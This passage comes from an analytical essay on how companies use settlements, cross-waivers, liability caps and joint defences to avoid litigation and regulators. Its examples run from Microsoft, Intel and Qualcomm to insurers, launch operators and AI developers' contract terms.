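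A bill in the US Senate, S. 1096, would presume a settlement unlawful if the generic company receives "anything of value" and agrees to delay or limit its product. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patents, argues in *Myths vs. Facts* (2026) that the bill would push companies to litigate to the end, and that generics that lose would reach patients later. It cites the multiple sclerosis drug Aubagio, whose maker Sanofi let generics enter in 2023, although some of the drug's patents ran until 2034. That looks like the example's compromise on a date, which *Actavis* already permits if no payment comes with it. Palikot and Pietola offer a better reason for caution. In their model, an incumbent that can pay some challengers to stay out is more willing to license others, so a complete ban on such payments could leave buyers with less competition.

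### Microsoft's payments to its European accusers

Other industries have no such filing duty, and some of their settlements have removed a regulator's allies. In December 1998, Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, that Microsoft was withholding technical information Sun needed to make its server software work properly with Windows. In March 2004, the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to share the information and to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft appealed, and several competitors and trade groups joined the case on the Commission's side. Microsoft settled with many of its opponents between 2003 and 2005.

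| Opponent | Date | Microsoft paid | What the opponent gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Warner | 2003 | $750 million | Claims over the Netscape browser |
| Sun Microsystems | April 2004 | Nearly $2 billion, partly for patents | Antitrust claims |
| Novell | November 2004 | $536 million | Antitrust claims over its NetWare software, and its role in the European case |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | November 2004 | About $20 million | Its European complaint, its role in the European case and a possible appeal to the US Supreme Court |
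| RealNetworks | October 2005 | $761 million, including $301 million for a music and games partnership | Its US lawsuit and its role in the European and South Korean cases |

Time Warner and Sun had also left the European case by November 2004 (Agence Europe, 2004). *The Antitrust Price Tag* (Directions on Microsoft, October 2005) put Microsoft's antitrust fines and settlements since 2003 at more than $5.6 billion, about nine times the European fine.

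Most of this money paid for more than silence. Novell and RealNetworks had claims for damages in the United States, and Microsoft (2004) announced that it would also drop its counterclaims against Novell over NetWare. Novell kept the right to sue over its former word processor, WordPerfect, and did so within days. But along with their own claims, the companies gave up helping the European Commission with its case, and the Commission had no say in how that help was valued.

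The payment to CCIA, a trade association, is harder to explain as compensation for lost business. BetaNews' *Microsoft Critic Nets $9.75m in Settlement* (2004) reported that almost half of it went to the association's president, Ed Black, with the approval of board members Sun, Yahoo and Oracle. RealNetworks told the EU court that CCIA had no power to withdraw, but the judge replied that he had no authority to decide whether the association had followed its own rules. RealNetworks also settled less than a year later.

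The CCIA had argued in court that the U.S. government's 2001 settlement with Microsoft was too weak. As part of its own deal with the company, it agreed not to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Massachusetts, the only state that had appealed, had also decided to stop. Microsoft (2004) announced that the agreement effectively ended the seven-year American case. Nobody asked the Supreme Court to hear the case after the deal, though the Court might well have refused.

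The European case against Microsoft survived the withdrawal of Novell and CCIA. At a meeting after they withdrew, Microsoft and the other parties agreed that the evidence the two had already submitted would stay in the file and that the judge could use it, according to the Court of First Instance (2004), the EU court that heard Microsoft's appeal. In December 2004, the judge refused to suspend the Commission's orders, and in 2007 the court upheld almost all of the Commission's decision. When RealNetworks settled, a Commission spokesman called the deal "completely irrelevant" to the case, according to CFO.

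That was probably too confident, because the Commission still had to judge whether the technical information Microsoft released was good enough, and engineers at Sun and Novell could have helped. The Commission hired an outside computer scientist to monitor Microsoft and fined the company again in 2006 and 2008 for failing to comply. Some of the Commission's allies stayed in the case until the end, including Free Software Foundation Europe, a non-profit that had no damages claim to settle.

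The private deals also gave the complainants benefits that other companies could not demand. Microsoft (2005) promised RealNetworks long-term access to Windows media technology and better treatment of its files in the next version of Windows. Microsoft's top lawyer, Brad Smith, presented the settlements as progress. ARN reported that when the Novell deal came out, he told reporters that companies could now settle antitrust issues they used to leave "to the government to resolve".

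### Intel's settlement with AMD

AMD had accused Intel of rewarding computer makers for not using AMD's processors. In November 2009, Intel agreed to pay AMD $1.25 billion and to follow a set of rules on its business practices. The two companies also signed the new cross-licence covered in the section on semiconductors. In return, AMD dropped an antitrust lawsuit in Delaware and two in Japan and agreed to withdraw all its complaints to regulators worldwide, according to AMD (2009).

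When AMD settled with Intel, regulators lost the company that knew most about the harm, but several had already collected their evidence. The European Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion in May, and New York's attorney general had sued Intel a week before the settlement. The FTC sued in December, five weeks after the settlement. Its complaint also covered Intel's treatment of the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, which AMD's settlement could not resolve.

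The FTC's case also ended in a settlement, in August 2010, in which Intel paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. But the FTC obtained terms that AMD's agreement had not provided. Intel had to stop paying computer makers to buy only its chips. It also had to loosen its patent agreements with AMD, Nvidia and Via, another chip maker, so that a merger would not immediately expose them to a patent suit from Intel. This softened a term that AMD, negotiating for itself, had accepted in the 2009 cross-licence, which ended AMD's rights if it came under new control.

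Intel's settlement with AMD ended AMD's Delaware lawsuit, which was due for trial in 2010. A trial would have made the evidence public and produced a ruling that computer makers or buyers could have used. AMD's withdrawal did not end the European case. Intel fought the fine until a court cancelled it in 2022, and the Commission imposed a smaller one in 2023.

### Qualcomm's payments to Apple

Microsoft and Intel settled with companies that had already complained, whereas Qualcomm's payments to Apple gave Apple a reason not to complain. Qualcomm makes the modem chips that connect phones to mobile networks and charges phone makers for its patents. The factories that assembled iPhones paid those royalties and passed the cost on to Apple. In a 2013 agreement, Qualcomm promised Apple regular payments that offset part of the cost. Apple later alleged that the payments depended on Apple not challenging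 Qualcomm's patent licensing in court or before regulators, or encouraging others to do so.

The FTC focused on other payments under contracts from 2011 and 2013. It alleged that Apple would lose them if it bought modem chips from anyone else, and that this kept competitors such as Intel out of the iPhone until 2016.

Apple's agreement with Qualcomm allowed it to answer questions from government agencies. When South Korea's competition regulator investigated Qualcomm, Apple answered its questions, and Qualcomm stopped paying Apple. Apple sued for almost $1 billion in January 2017, three days after the FTC filed its own case against Qualcomm. Qualcomm argued that Apple had gone beyond answering questions by misleading the regulator and urging Samsung to complain. In March 2019, a federal judge in San Diego ruled that Qualcomm owed Apple the money.

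A month later, as their main trial opened, Apple and Qualcomm settled all their lawsuits against each other worldwide. Apple paid Qualcomm an undisclosed sum, took a six-year patent licence and agreed to buy Qualcomm's chips again. By then, the FTC's own trial was over and Apple's executives had testified for the agency. Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019.

In August 2020, three appeals judges unanimously reversed Koh's ruling. They found that the payments for using Qualcomm's chips had not shut competitors out of a substantial part of the market. Apple had also ended the contracts years before, which left nothing to prohibit. The FTC dropped the case in March 2021. The FTC lost on the law and on the evidence of harm, not because of the settlement with Apple.

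Enforcement may have suffered more before the settlement. From 2013 until Qualcomm's payments to Apple stopped, Apple, one of Qualcomm's largest customers, risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars if it complained to regulators. Nobody knows whether it would have complained sooner without the payments.

### Google and Microsoft's regulatory truce

In April 2016, Google and Microsoft agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other and planned to settle future concerns between themselves, according to *Microsoft and Google make regulatory peace treaty*.

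Microsoft had more complaints to withdraw than Google did. *Microsoft, Google To Stop Calling Regulatory Foul on Each Other* (Mackie, 2016) reports that Microsoft told the European Commission in 2011 that Google was withholding content from competing search engines. Microsoft also backed FairSearch, a group of companies campaigning against Google. Google had complained to the US Justice Department in 2007 that Windows Vista discouraged competing search tools. Neither company named the complaints it was withdrawing. Microsoft also left FairSearch and another group critical of Google, according to *Microsoft and Google Say They’ll Play Nice With Each Other* (Reisinger, 2016).

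The Commission had charged Google two days earlier with abusing the dominance of its Android phone software. That case continued, as did an older one over Google's shopping search results. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in the shopping case in 2017 and €4.34 billion in the Android case in 2018. Other complainants remained, including the rest of FairSearch's members. The Commission lost Microsoft's help with later problems, though nobody can measure how much that mattered.

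In mid-2021, the *Financial Times* reported that the truce had expired that April and that the companies had not renewed it. Google later became one of Microsoft's most active critics over cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power. In 2022, CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, complained to the Commission that Microsoft's software licences made it expensive to use other companies' clouds. Microsoft settled in July 2024. Tech Monitor's *Microsoft settles antitrust complaint with CISPE for €20m* reports that the group withdrew its complaint in return for €20 million, refunds for members and better prices. Bloomberg reported that Google had offered CISPE a package worth about €470 million to continue with the complaint.

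Microsoft settled with the cloud companies in CISPE before the Commission had opened a formal investigation, so the deal, unlike Novell's or AMD's withdrawal, could stop a case from starting. Google, which had no truce with Microsoft to honour, filed its own complaint two months later and kept the issue in front of the regulator. It withdrew the complaint in November 2025, after the Commission had opened its own inquiries into cloud computing. *EU Cloud Competition* (2025), published by CCIA Europe, the European arm of the association that Microsoft paid in 2004, objected that the CISPE settlement served only "a limited group of providers".

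### Promises not to go to a regulator

A company may lawfully withdraw a complaint, and a settlement may require it to, but the regulator doesn't have to stop investigating. The European Commission can investigate on its own initiative, and it can fine companies that give it false information or withhold documents it has formally ordered them to produce. The FTC can also demand documents and testimony. A confidentiality clause doesn't excuse a company from complying with such demands, so careful lawyers include an exception for them, like the one in Apple's agreement with Qualcomm.

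The law is less settled on promises not to volunteer information. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term if the public interest in breaking it clearly outweighs the interest in keeping it. In *EEOC v. Astra* (1996), an appeals court stopped an employer from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the federal agency that investigates discrimination. Since 2011, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule has prohibited companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities law violations. These protections were designed for individuals. A court may have less sympathy for a large company that had lawyers and chose to accept money for its silence, though the public's interest in the information is the same.

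In many American states, it is a crime to accept money in exchange for not reporting a crime, although some exempt victims who take no more than fair compensation. A company that suffers a break-in can therefore settle its claim for damages, but it takes a legal risk if it also accepts payment for keeping the break-in from the police.

A firm can hold another company to a promise that no court would enforce if it pays for the promise in instalments. Qualcomm could punish Apple for talking to the Korean regulator by stopping its payments, without going to court. When the payments stopped, Apple had to sue and waited more than two years for a ruling. A smaller company that depended on the payments might not have risked answering the regulator's questions fully.

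The *Actavis* ruling offers limited help because it concerned payments to stay out of a market, whereas a company that leaves a regulator's case can still sell whatever it likes. Outside the drug industry, regulators have no general right to receive such agreements automatically. AMD had to disclose its settlement with Intel because the deal was important to shareholders. Microsoft and CCIA kept their financial terms confidential, and the public learned of the payment to Black only because the *Financial Times* obtained the documents.

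## Contracts that give up claims in advance

Companies that do something risky together often agree beforehand to bear their own losses and claim nothing from each other, even if one of them is at fault. Motor insurers, oil companies and rocket operators have used these agreements, called cross-waivers, for decades. AI developers use standard terms with a similar effect, because a customer that has paid for harm done by a model can recover little from the developer.

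### Motor insurers

British motor insurers were signing "knock-for-knock" agreements by the 1920s. Under typical wording printed in the trade magazine Commercial Motor in 1925, each insurer would pay for the vehicle it insured after a collision between their customers, "irrespective of legal liability". Otherwise the insurers would have had to work out which driver was to blame, often in court. If their customers collided often enough, the payments between them would mostly have cancelled out. Commercial Motor's *Don't knock the knock-for-knock* (1978) defended the system because it saved expense and "legal argy-bargy".

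The insurers give up claims only against each other, and only for damage to vehicles. An injured person can still sue the driver. A driver can also claim for losses the policy doesn't cover, such as the excess (the first part of a repair bill, which the driver pays). In a case reported by the Jamaica Gleaner (2012), an insurer said that the other driver's insurer would pay these losses and that its own customer, who was not at fault, would keep his no-claim discount.

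These agreements favoured insurers that sold third-party policies over those that sold comprehensive ones. A comprehensive policy also pays for the customer's own car, while a third-party policy pays only for damage the customer does to other people. Suppose that customers of a comprehensive insurer and a third-party insurer collide 100 times, with £1,000 of damage to each car, and that each side is at fault half the time. Without an agreement, the comprehensive insurer pays £100,000 and the third-party insurer £50,000. Under knock-for-knock, the comprehensive insurer pays £150,000, made up of £100,000 for its own customers' cars and £50,000 for the cars they damaged through their own fault, and the third-party insurer pays nothing.

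According to The Independent's *Motor insurance myth hits the crash barrier*, this imbalance led comprehensive insurers to cancel their agreements. Merrell (1994), in *Car insurance costs 'to fall by 10 per cent'*, reported that Guardian had just withdrawn from its agreements because of competition from insurers that sold directly to the public. AA Insurance expected premiums to fall by as much as 10 per cent that year, partly because comprehensive customers would no longer subsidise the rest. A cross-waiver, like an unwritten truce, lasts only while it suits each party. According to the insurer ICICI Lombard, Indian insurers avoid the problem by applying their waivers only if both drivers have cover for their own cars.

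Competition authorities may also object when a whole industry signs one agreement. The New Zealand Commerce Commission's *The Insurance Council of New Zealand (Incorporated)* records that the Commission declined in 1989 to authorise the industry's knock-for-knock agreement.

### Offshore oil

An oil company, a rig owner and many contractors work together on an offshore rig, and a mistake by any of them can injure the others' workers. Their contracts usually include mutual hold-harmless clauses, under which each company pays for injuries to its own employees and damage to its own equipment, whoever caused them. An injured worker can still sue the company at fault, but the worker's employer then reimburses that company. The oil company usually pays for oil that escapes from the well, and the rig's owner pays for spills from the rig. Each company can then insure the people and property it knows,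 and a small contractor needs no insurance against destroying someone else's rig.

Some contracts exclude gross negligence (extreme carelessness) from the claims given up, while others expressly include it. Louisiana law voids many oilfield clauses that would make one company pay for deaths or injuries caused by another's negligence.

The Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. BP, which operated the well, had promised in a clause of this kind to protect the rig's owner, Transocean, from claims over oil from the well. In January 2012, a federal judge in New Orleans held BP to that promise for compensation owed to outsiders, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. The promise did not cover punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. In 2014, the judge put 30 per cent of the fault on Transocean and 67 per cent on BP.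 By then, Transocean had agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, which it could not pass on to BP.

### Rocket launches

Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, every commercial launch licence must require the operator to exchange waivers of claims with its customers, contractors and subcontractors. Each participant bears its own property damage and takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees. The government also waives its claims, but only for losses above the insurance that the operator must buy for government property.

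Congress created this system in 1988, after launch companies testified that they had to "bet the company" on each flight. According to a 2002 study by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, the waivers mean that participants don't need insurance against claims from each other, so they don't use up the limited amount that insurers will sell for space launches. Component makers that might otherwise refuse to supply a rocket are also more willing to take part. The waivers also stop insurers from suing other participants to recover what they paid out.

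Launch participants give up claims against each other under a law that also provides money for people outside the launch. The launch operator can't sign away outsiders' claims, so it must insure against them, with a policy that also covers all the other participants. The FAA sets the amount of insurance so that the chance of larger claims is about one in 10 million, up to a limit of $500 million. Congress may pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation since 1989, for claims above the insured amount.

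The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reciprocal waiver of claims requirements* makes an exception for wilful misconduct. The FAA's *Reciprocal Waiver of Claims Requirements* (2024), a guide with model contracts, adds that waivers don't cover gross negligence either. But the guide isn't binding, and its model contracts mention only wilful misconduct, so a court might enforce a waiver against a victim of gross negligence. The model contracts leave employees free to sue. Until September 2028, the statute also requires waivers between passengers and the launch operator, so passengers have less protection than employees.

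### What waivers do to care

A company that won't have to pay for damage has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a supplier can spend $2 million on tests that cut the chance of a failed launch from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A failure would destroy $20 million of the supplier's property and $100 million of other companies'. If the supplier must pay for all the damage, the tests save it $4.8 million on average (4 per cent of $120 million), so it runs them. Under a cross-waiver it bears only the loss of its own property, so the tests save it just $0.8 million and it has no financial reason to run them.

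The waiver costs the companies $2.8 million on average in this example. It also saves legal fees, but only $0.1 million per launch on average if a lawsuit would cost $10 million and follow 1 per cent of launches. The companies can still solve the problem by writing the tests into their contract, which the FAA guide allows. This works if the customer can check that the supplier ran them, but it works badly if the customer can't judge the supplier's precautions, as is often the case for a company that rents access to an AI model.

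Waivers can also make the party that bears the loss more careful. A satellite owner that can't sue has more reason to choose a reliable rocket. Making the launch company liable would strengthen its incentive to be careful but weaken the owner's, so neither rule gives both the full incentive.

Insurance can make a company even less careful, because the company no longer bears the loss. But insurers can inspect the companies they cover, charge riskier ones more or refuse to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the loss of care. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to discipline companies over those.

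The evidence on waivers is thin. The FAA reported in 2002 that American launch sites had the best safety record in the world, but the government supervised safety at most of them, and no accident had yet tested the waivers. Research on car insurance is a closer test of whether limiting lawsuits makes people less careful. In the 1970s, several American states restricted lawsuits between drivers and made each driver's own insurer pay for injuries. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that this had increased road deaths, while Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no such effect. However, drivers have a strong reason to be careful whatever the law says, because they risk their own lives in a crash, and an AI developer whose model injures a stranger has no comparable reason.

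### The terms on which AI developers sell their models

Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the terms that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI set for companies that build products on their models. All five supplied their models "as is", with no guarantee of quality or accuracy. Most capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic also required business customers to cover its costs from almost any claim related to their use of its models, even if they had followed its rules. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that small companies had too little bargaining power to change these terms.

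Customers soon got better terms on copyright. Between October and December 2023, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed someone's intellectual property. Lawsuits over training data had made customers nervous, and each developer risked losing business to rivals that offered this protection. The developers did not face the same pressure to accept responsibility for physical accidents or break-ins.

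| Term | October 2023 | Standard business terms in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the developer's liability | Usually $200 or less, or the price paid | Usually the fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| What the developer covers for the customer | The comparison listed nothing | Intellectual property claims by outsiders, with exceptions |
| What the customer covers for the developer | From breaches of the terms to, at Anthropic, almost any claim | Mainly claims over the customer's data or its misuse of the service |
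| Where disputes go | Not compared | Arbitration at Anthropic; California courts at Google Cloud |
| Using the service to build a competing model | Not compared | Forbidden by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with some exceptions |

The table describes the terms for business customers who don't negotiate. The limit on liability often doesn't apply to the indemnities, so a customer may owe the developer far more than it could recover from the developer for an accident. Large customers negotiate their own contracts and seldom publish them. Some of those customers are frontier firms, and outsiders can't tell which claims they have given up.

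Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a judge. It is often quicker, but the hearings are usually closed and the decision, like a settlement, sets no precedent.

A contractual ban on building competing models lets a developer sue for breach of contract if a rival trains a model on its output, without proving that the output was secret or covered by copyright. But when the staff of two frontier firms use each other's models, both firms may hold such claims, and then each has a reason not to sue the other.

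### Who ends up paying the victim

Recourse is the right of a company that has paid a victim to recover money from another company that was also responsible. Suppose a deployer's AI agent causes €10 million of harm and the victim sues the deployer, which pays in full. A court finds the developer 60 per cent at fault. Without a contract term on liability, the deployer can normally recover €6 million. But if the contract caps recovery at the fees the deployer paid in the past year, and those were €200,000, the developer pays 2 per cent of the cost and the deployer bears the remaining €9.8 million.

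The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose €300,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of this accident from 10 to 2 per cent. The testing would save the developer an average of €480,000 (8 per cent of €6 million) without the cap but only €16,000 with it, so it is worth its cost only without the cap.

The result changes if the victim sues the developer instead. Here is how the cost would fall in each case, if the cap covers recourse claims and both companies can pay:

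| Whom the victim sues | Contract between the companies | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either company | Nothing on liability | €4 million | €6 million |
| The deployer | Each side's liability capped at €200,000 | €9.8 million | €0.2 million |
| The developer | Each side's liability capped at €200,000 | €0.2 million | €9.8 million |
| The developer | Deployer indemnifies the developer without a cap | €10 million | Nothing |
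| Both, where the law makes each pay only its share | Each side's liability capped at €200,000 | €4 million | €6 million |

A cap therefore protects the developer best when victims sue the deployer, whose name is on the product. It does not stop a victim from suing the developer directly, because the victim never signed the contract. In the last row the cap has no effect, because neither company pays more than its share, so neither has anything to recover from the other.

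Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from any one of the responsible parties, while under proportionate liability each party owes only its share. Proportionate liability makes waivers between companies matter less, but if one company can't pay, the victim loses that company's share. It also makes the division of fault more important, and juries may divide fault oddly when an AI system is involved.

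Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in imaginary cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. After learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the person using the system in 27 to 73 per cent of those judgments, depending on how the researchers counted. The participants worked alone online, so real juries, which hear lawyers and deliberate together, might decide differently.

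### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products first put on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except free, open-source software supplied non-commercially. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer and from the maker of a defective component. If an AI model makes a medical app dangerous, the patient may be able to claim from both the app's maker and the model's developer.

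No contract can limit or exclude either company's liability to the injured person. Each can be liable for the whole loss, and neither can reduce what it owes by blaming someone else. The victim must normally prove the defect, but a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

These protections don't cover contracts between companies. EU law lets a company that has paid the victim pursue others that were liable, but only "in accordance with national law", so national courts decide whether a liability cap between a deployer and a developer holds. German law, for instance, doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own deliberate wrongdoing in advance, and German courts strike down some caps in standard terms even between businesses.

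The directive mentions advance waivers of recourse only when it allows a manufacturer that builds software into its product to agree not to recover from the software's maker, if that maker is a small company. EU rules define a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual sales or assets, so no frontier firm qualifies. A court might conclude that waivers protecting larger companies are invalid, or that the directive leaves them to national law. The second reading fits the directive's wording better, since the directive refers questions of recourse to national law throughout.

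The directive would not help one frontier firm sue another, because it compensates only individuals. It covers injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work at all.

### Colorado's rule on shared fault

Colorado limits what companies can agree between themselves, but only for discrimination claims. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Non-discrimination requirement in Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. From January 2027, the law applies to automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. If such a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court divides the fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed.

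Colorado's act voids any contract term that would protect either company from paying for its own part in the discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that this may lead companies to adopt precautions that the act no longer requires. An earlier version required companies to assess the effects of their systems and run a programme to manage the risks. A developer that can't pass its share of the damages to customers still has a financial reason to do both.

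The Colorado General Assembly did not mention liability caps in the act. The act bans terms that have "the effect of" holding a company harmless, and a cap of €200,000 on a €6 million share comes close to that. But it also preserves other commercial terms between businesses. A developer could argue that a cap is one of them, and a court would have to decide.

Frontier firms may escape the rule in other ways. The act leaves out chatbots that answer questions or generate content if nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A developer is also not liable if a deployer uses its system for a purpose the developer did not intend, document or sell it for. A developer can therefore use its terms to narrow its responsibility, although the act stops it from contracting out of the responsibility that remains.

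### Insurers that sue in a company's place

An insurer that pays a claim usually gains the right to sue whoever caused the loss in the insured company's place, which is called subrogation. Insurers could be useful plaintiffs in a concentrated industry because they neither build models nor need the defendant's computing capacity. If a break-in costs a frontier firm $50 million and its insurer pays, the insurer may want to recover the money from a rival that the firm would never sue.

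A deployer's insurer gets only the rights that the deployer had. If the deployer agreed to a €200,000 cap, its insurer can recover at most that amount. A cross-waiver of the whole claim leaves the insurer with nothing to recover, and insurance policies often allow customers to sign such waivers before a loss, though not after it. A victim's insurer is in a stronger position, because the victim never agreed to the cap. The directive expressly allows claims by someone who has taken over an injured person's rights. A health insurer that pays for a patient's treatment could therefore claim that cost from the developer, if national law or the insurance contract transfers the patient's rights.

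Insurers do sue companies that work with their customers. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, insurers paid most of the compensation that the platform's operator owed. They then sued contractors whose employees had died, because each contractor had promised to indemnify the operator. In 2002, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the insurers because the contracts contained indemnities instead of a complete waiver of claims.

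The motor insurers show why this may not work in a small industry. They gave up their right to sue each other because they were on opposite sides of so many accidents that suing wasn't worthwhile. A few insurers covering a few frontier firms might do the same. Some insurers may not cover the risk at all, and an insurer that doesn't cover a loss never gains the right to sue over it. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

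Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for catastrophic harm by the main AI developers, ideally owned jointly by those developers. Such an insurer would see every developer's risks and could charge careless ones more. But insurers generally can't sue their customers over a loss they have insured, so an insurer that covered every frontier firm generally couldn't sue any of them over such a loss.

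## How repeat defendants deal with outside plaintiffs

A smoker with lung cancer or an author whose book a company copied has no contract with the defendant and no reason to fear a countersuit. In the truce model, such people are outsiders, who sue whenever a claim is worth more than it costs to bring. Most of them sue only once, but a large company is often a repeat defendant, which faces so many suits that it cares about future rulings as well as the current case. It can choose which disputes reach a judge. If a few companies face the same accusation, they can also mount a joint defense.

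### Choosing which cases reach a judge

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", such as accident victims, and "repeat players", such as insurance companies. A repeat player knows the procedure, has specialists ready and can lose some cases without serious harm. It also gains from a favourable ruling long after the case is over. It therefore settles the cases that are likely to produce a bad rule, and fights or appeals those that are likely to produce a good one. The one-shotter usually needs the money more than the precedent and accepts the offer. The resulting precedents tend to favour repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

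Suppose a company faces 100 claims of $1 million each, in addition to one already in court, and the law is unsettled. A defeat in court would raise the expected cost of the other claims by $50 million, and a victory would lower it by $20 million. If the plaintiff in court has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a ruling would cost the company $36 million on average (80 per cent of $50 million minus 20 per cent of $20 million), plus $0.8 million in damages. The company would therefore be willing to pay almost $37 million to settle a claim worth $0.8 million to the plaintiff. If the plaintiff's chance is only 20 per cent, a ruling is worth about $6 million to the company, so it has good reason to refuse even a cheap settlement.

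Galanter's main example comes from a 1966 study by Stewart Macaulay of American car dealers who sued manufacturers for cancelling their franchises. A manufacturer could justify spending $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future. Manufacturers settled when the facts favoured the dealer, fought when they didn't, and won a run of court rulings.

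Galanter called the essay speculative and listed several limits. Few lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rules are. The employees who manage a company's lawsuits sometimes fight or settle to protect their own careers. A settlement can work somewhat like a precedent if plaintiffs' lawyers tell each other what their clients received.

### Judgment-sharing agreements

Galanter suggested that repeat players find it easier to act together because there are few of them. In American antitrust cases, defendants can do this by agreeing how to divide a judgment. Each company that joined a price-fixing conspiracy owes the plaintiffs the whole tripled damages, and since a 1981 Supreme Court ruling, a company that pays has had no right to recover a share from the others.

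Suppose customers sue three companies for fixing prices. Company A has 50 per cent of sales, B has 30 per cent and C has 20 per cent. The customers lost $100 million, which the law triples to $300 million. They have an even chance of winning, so a trial is worth $150 million to them. If the companies shared the cost in proportion to sales, A would expect to pay $75 million, B $45 million and C $30 million.

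The customers can do better by first settling with A for $30 million. The court subtracts that from any judgment, but B and C would still owe the other $270 million if they lost. A trial against them is therefore worth $135 million on average, and the customers expect $165 million in total. If B then also settles for $30 million, C alone faces a judgment of $240 million. A trial would cost C $120 million on average, four times its share, so it may pay nearly that much to settle. Each company therefore hurries to settle before the others do.

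A judgment-sharing agreement fixes each defendant's share of any judgment in advance. A can settle, but it still owes B and C half of any judgment unless the customers promise to cut the judgment by half. If the customers make that promise in return for $30 million, they can win at most $150 million from B and C, and their expected total falls to $105 million. If A settles without that promise, it would pay $30 million now and another $67.5 million on average later, which is more than it would expect to pay by going to trial.

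| Who has settled, for $30 million each | Still at stake, no agreement | Customers' expected total, no agreement | Still at stake, with agreement | Customers' expected total, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $300 million | $150 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| A | $270 million | $165 million | $150 million | $105 million |
| A and B | $240 million | $180 million | $60 million | $90 million |

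American judges have generally allowed these agreements. Kocoras (1995), in *In re Brand Name Prescription Drugs Antitrust Litigation*, upheld one between drug manufacturers and wholesalers. The manufacturers promised to pay the wholesalers' first $9 million in legal costs, and the contract capped the wholesalers' share of any judgment at $1 million. In return, the wholesalers released the manufacturers from claims over the same conduct, so the agreement also removed a group of possible plaintiffs.

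In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2022), Judge Durkin upheld a similar agreement among 14 defendants accused of fixing chicken prices. It required any company that settled to send the others a copy of the settlement within seven days. He accepted that the agreement might make it harder for plaintiffs to settle on good terms, but reasoned that they could still refuse and seek full damages from any defendant at trial. A ban on separate settlements would have troubled him more. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Orrick's *Antitrust Judgment-Sharing Agreements Remain Viable (For Now) After Supreme Court Denies Certiorari* (2024).

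Defendants have a fair argument for such agreements, because without them a company with a small part in a conspiracy might settle a weak case to avoid ruin. But plaintiffs also use cheap early settlements to get one company's help against the rest, so an agreement that makes such settlements unattractive can keep evidence inside the group.

### The tobacco companies' joint defence

American cigarette makers defended themselves together for four decades. According to Gehan's *Report of Special Master*, a court-appointed lawyer's findings on the companies' documents, the companies had shared legal materials and expert witnesses since at least 1954. Their policy was to fight every claim, whatever the cost, according to Dahiya and Yermack (1999) in *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*, whereas defendants in Galanter's pattern settle the dangerous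 cases.

The policy worked because plaintiffs' lawyers were usually paid only if they won. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds said the company won by "making that other son-of-bitch spend all of his" money. Smokers or their families filed more than 100 suits in the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, and dropped most of them. In the 1980s, a jury awarded $400,000 in a case against the cigarette maker Liggett, but an appeals court overturned the award, and the plaintiffs gave up after eight years for lack of money.

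A company can save money by fighting a case that would be cheaper to settle if doing so discourages other people from suing. If a trial costs $5 million and a settlement $1 million, fighting saves money once it prevents more than four further settlements. The company would also have to disclose less if fewer people sued.

The companies' cooperation went beyond the courtroom. Gehan describes a 1968 memo in which Philip Morris's research director mentioned a "gentlemans agreement" among the companies not to run biological experiments on smoke in their own laboratories. According to a 1970 memo by a British tobacco scientist, Reynolds closed its biology section after Philip Morris's president complained about it. Like the carmakers' agreement on pollution equipment, this agreement limited competition at the expense of people outside it.

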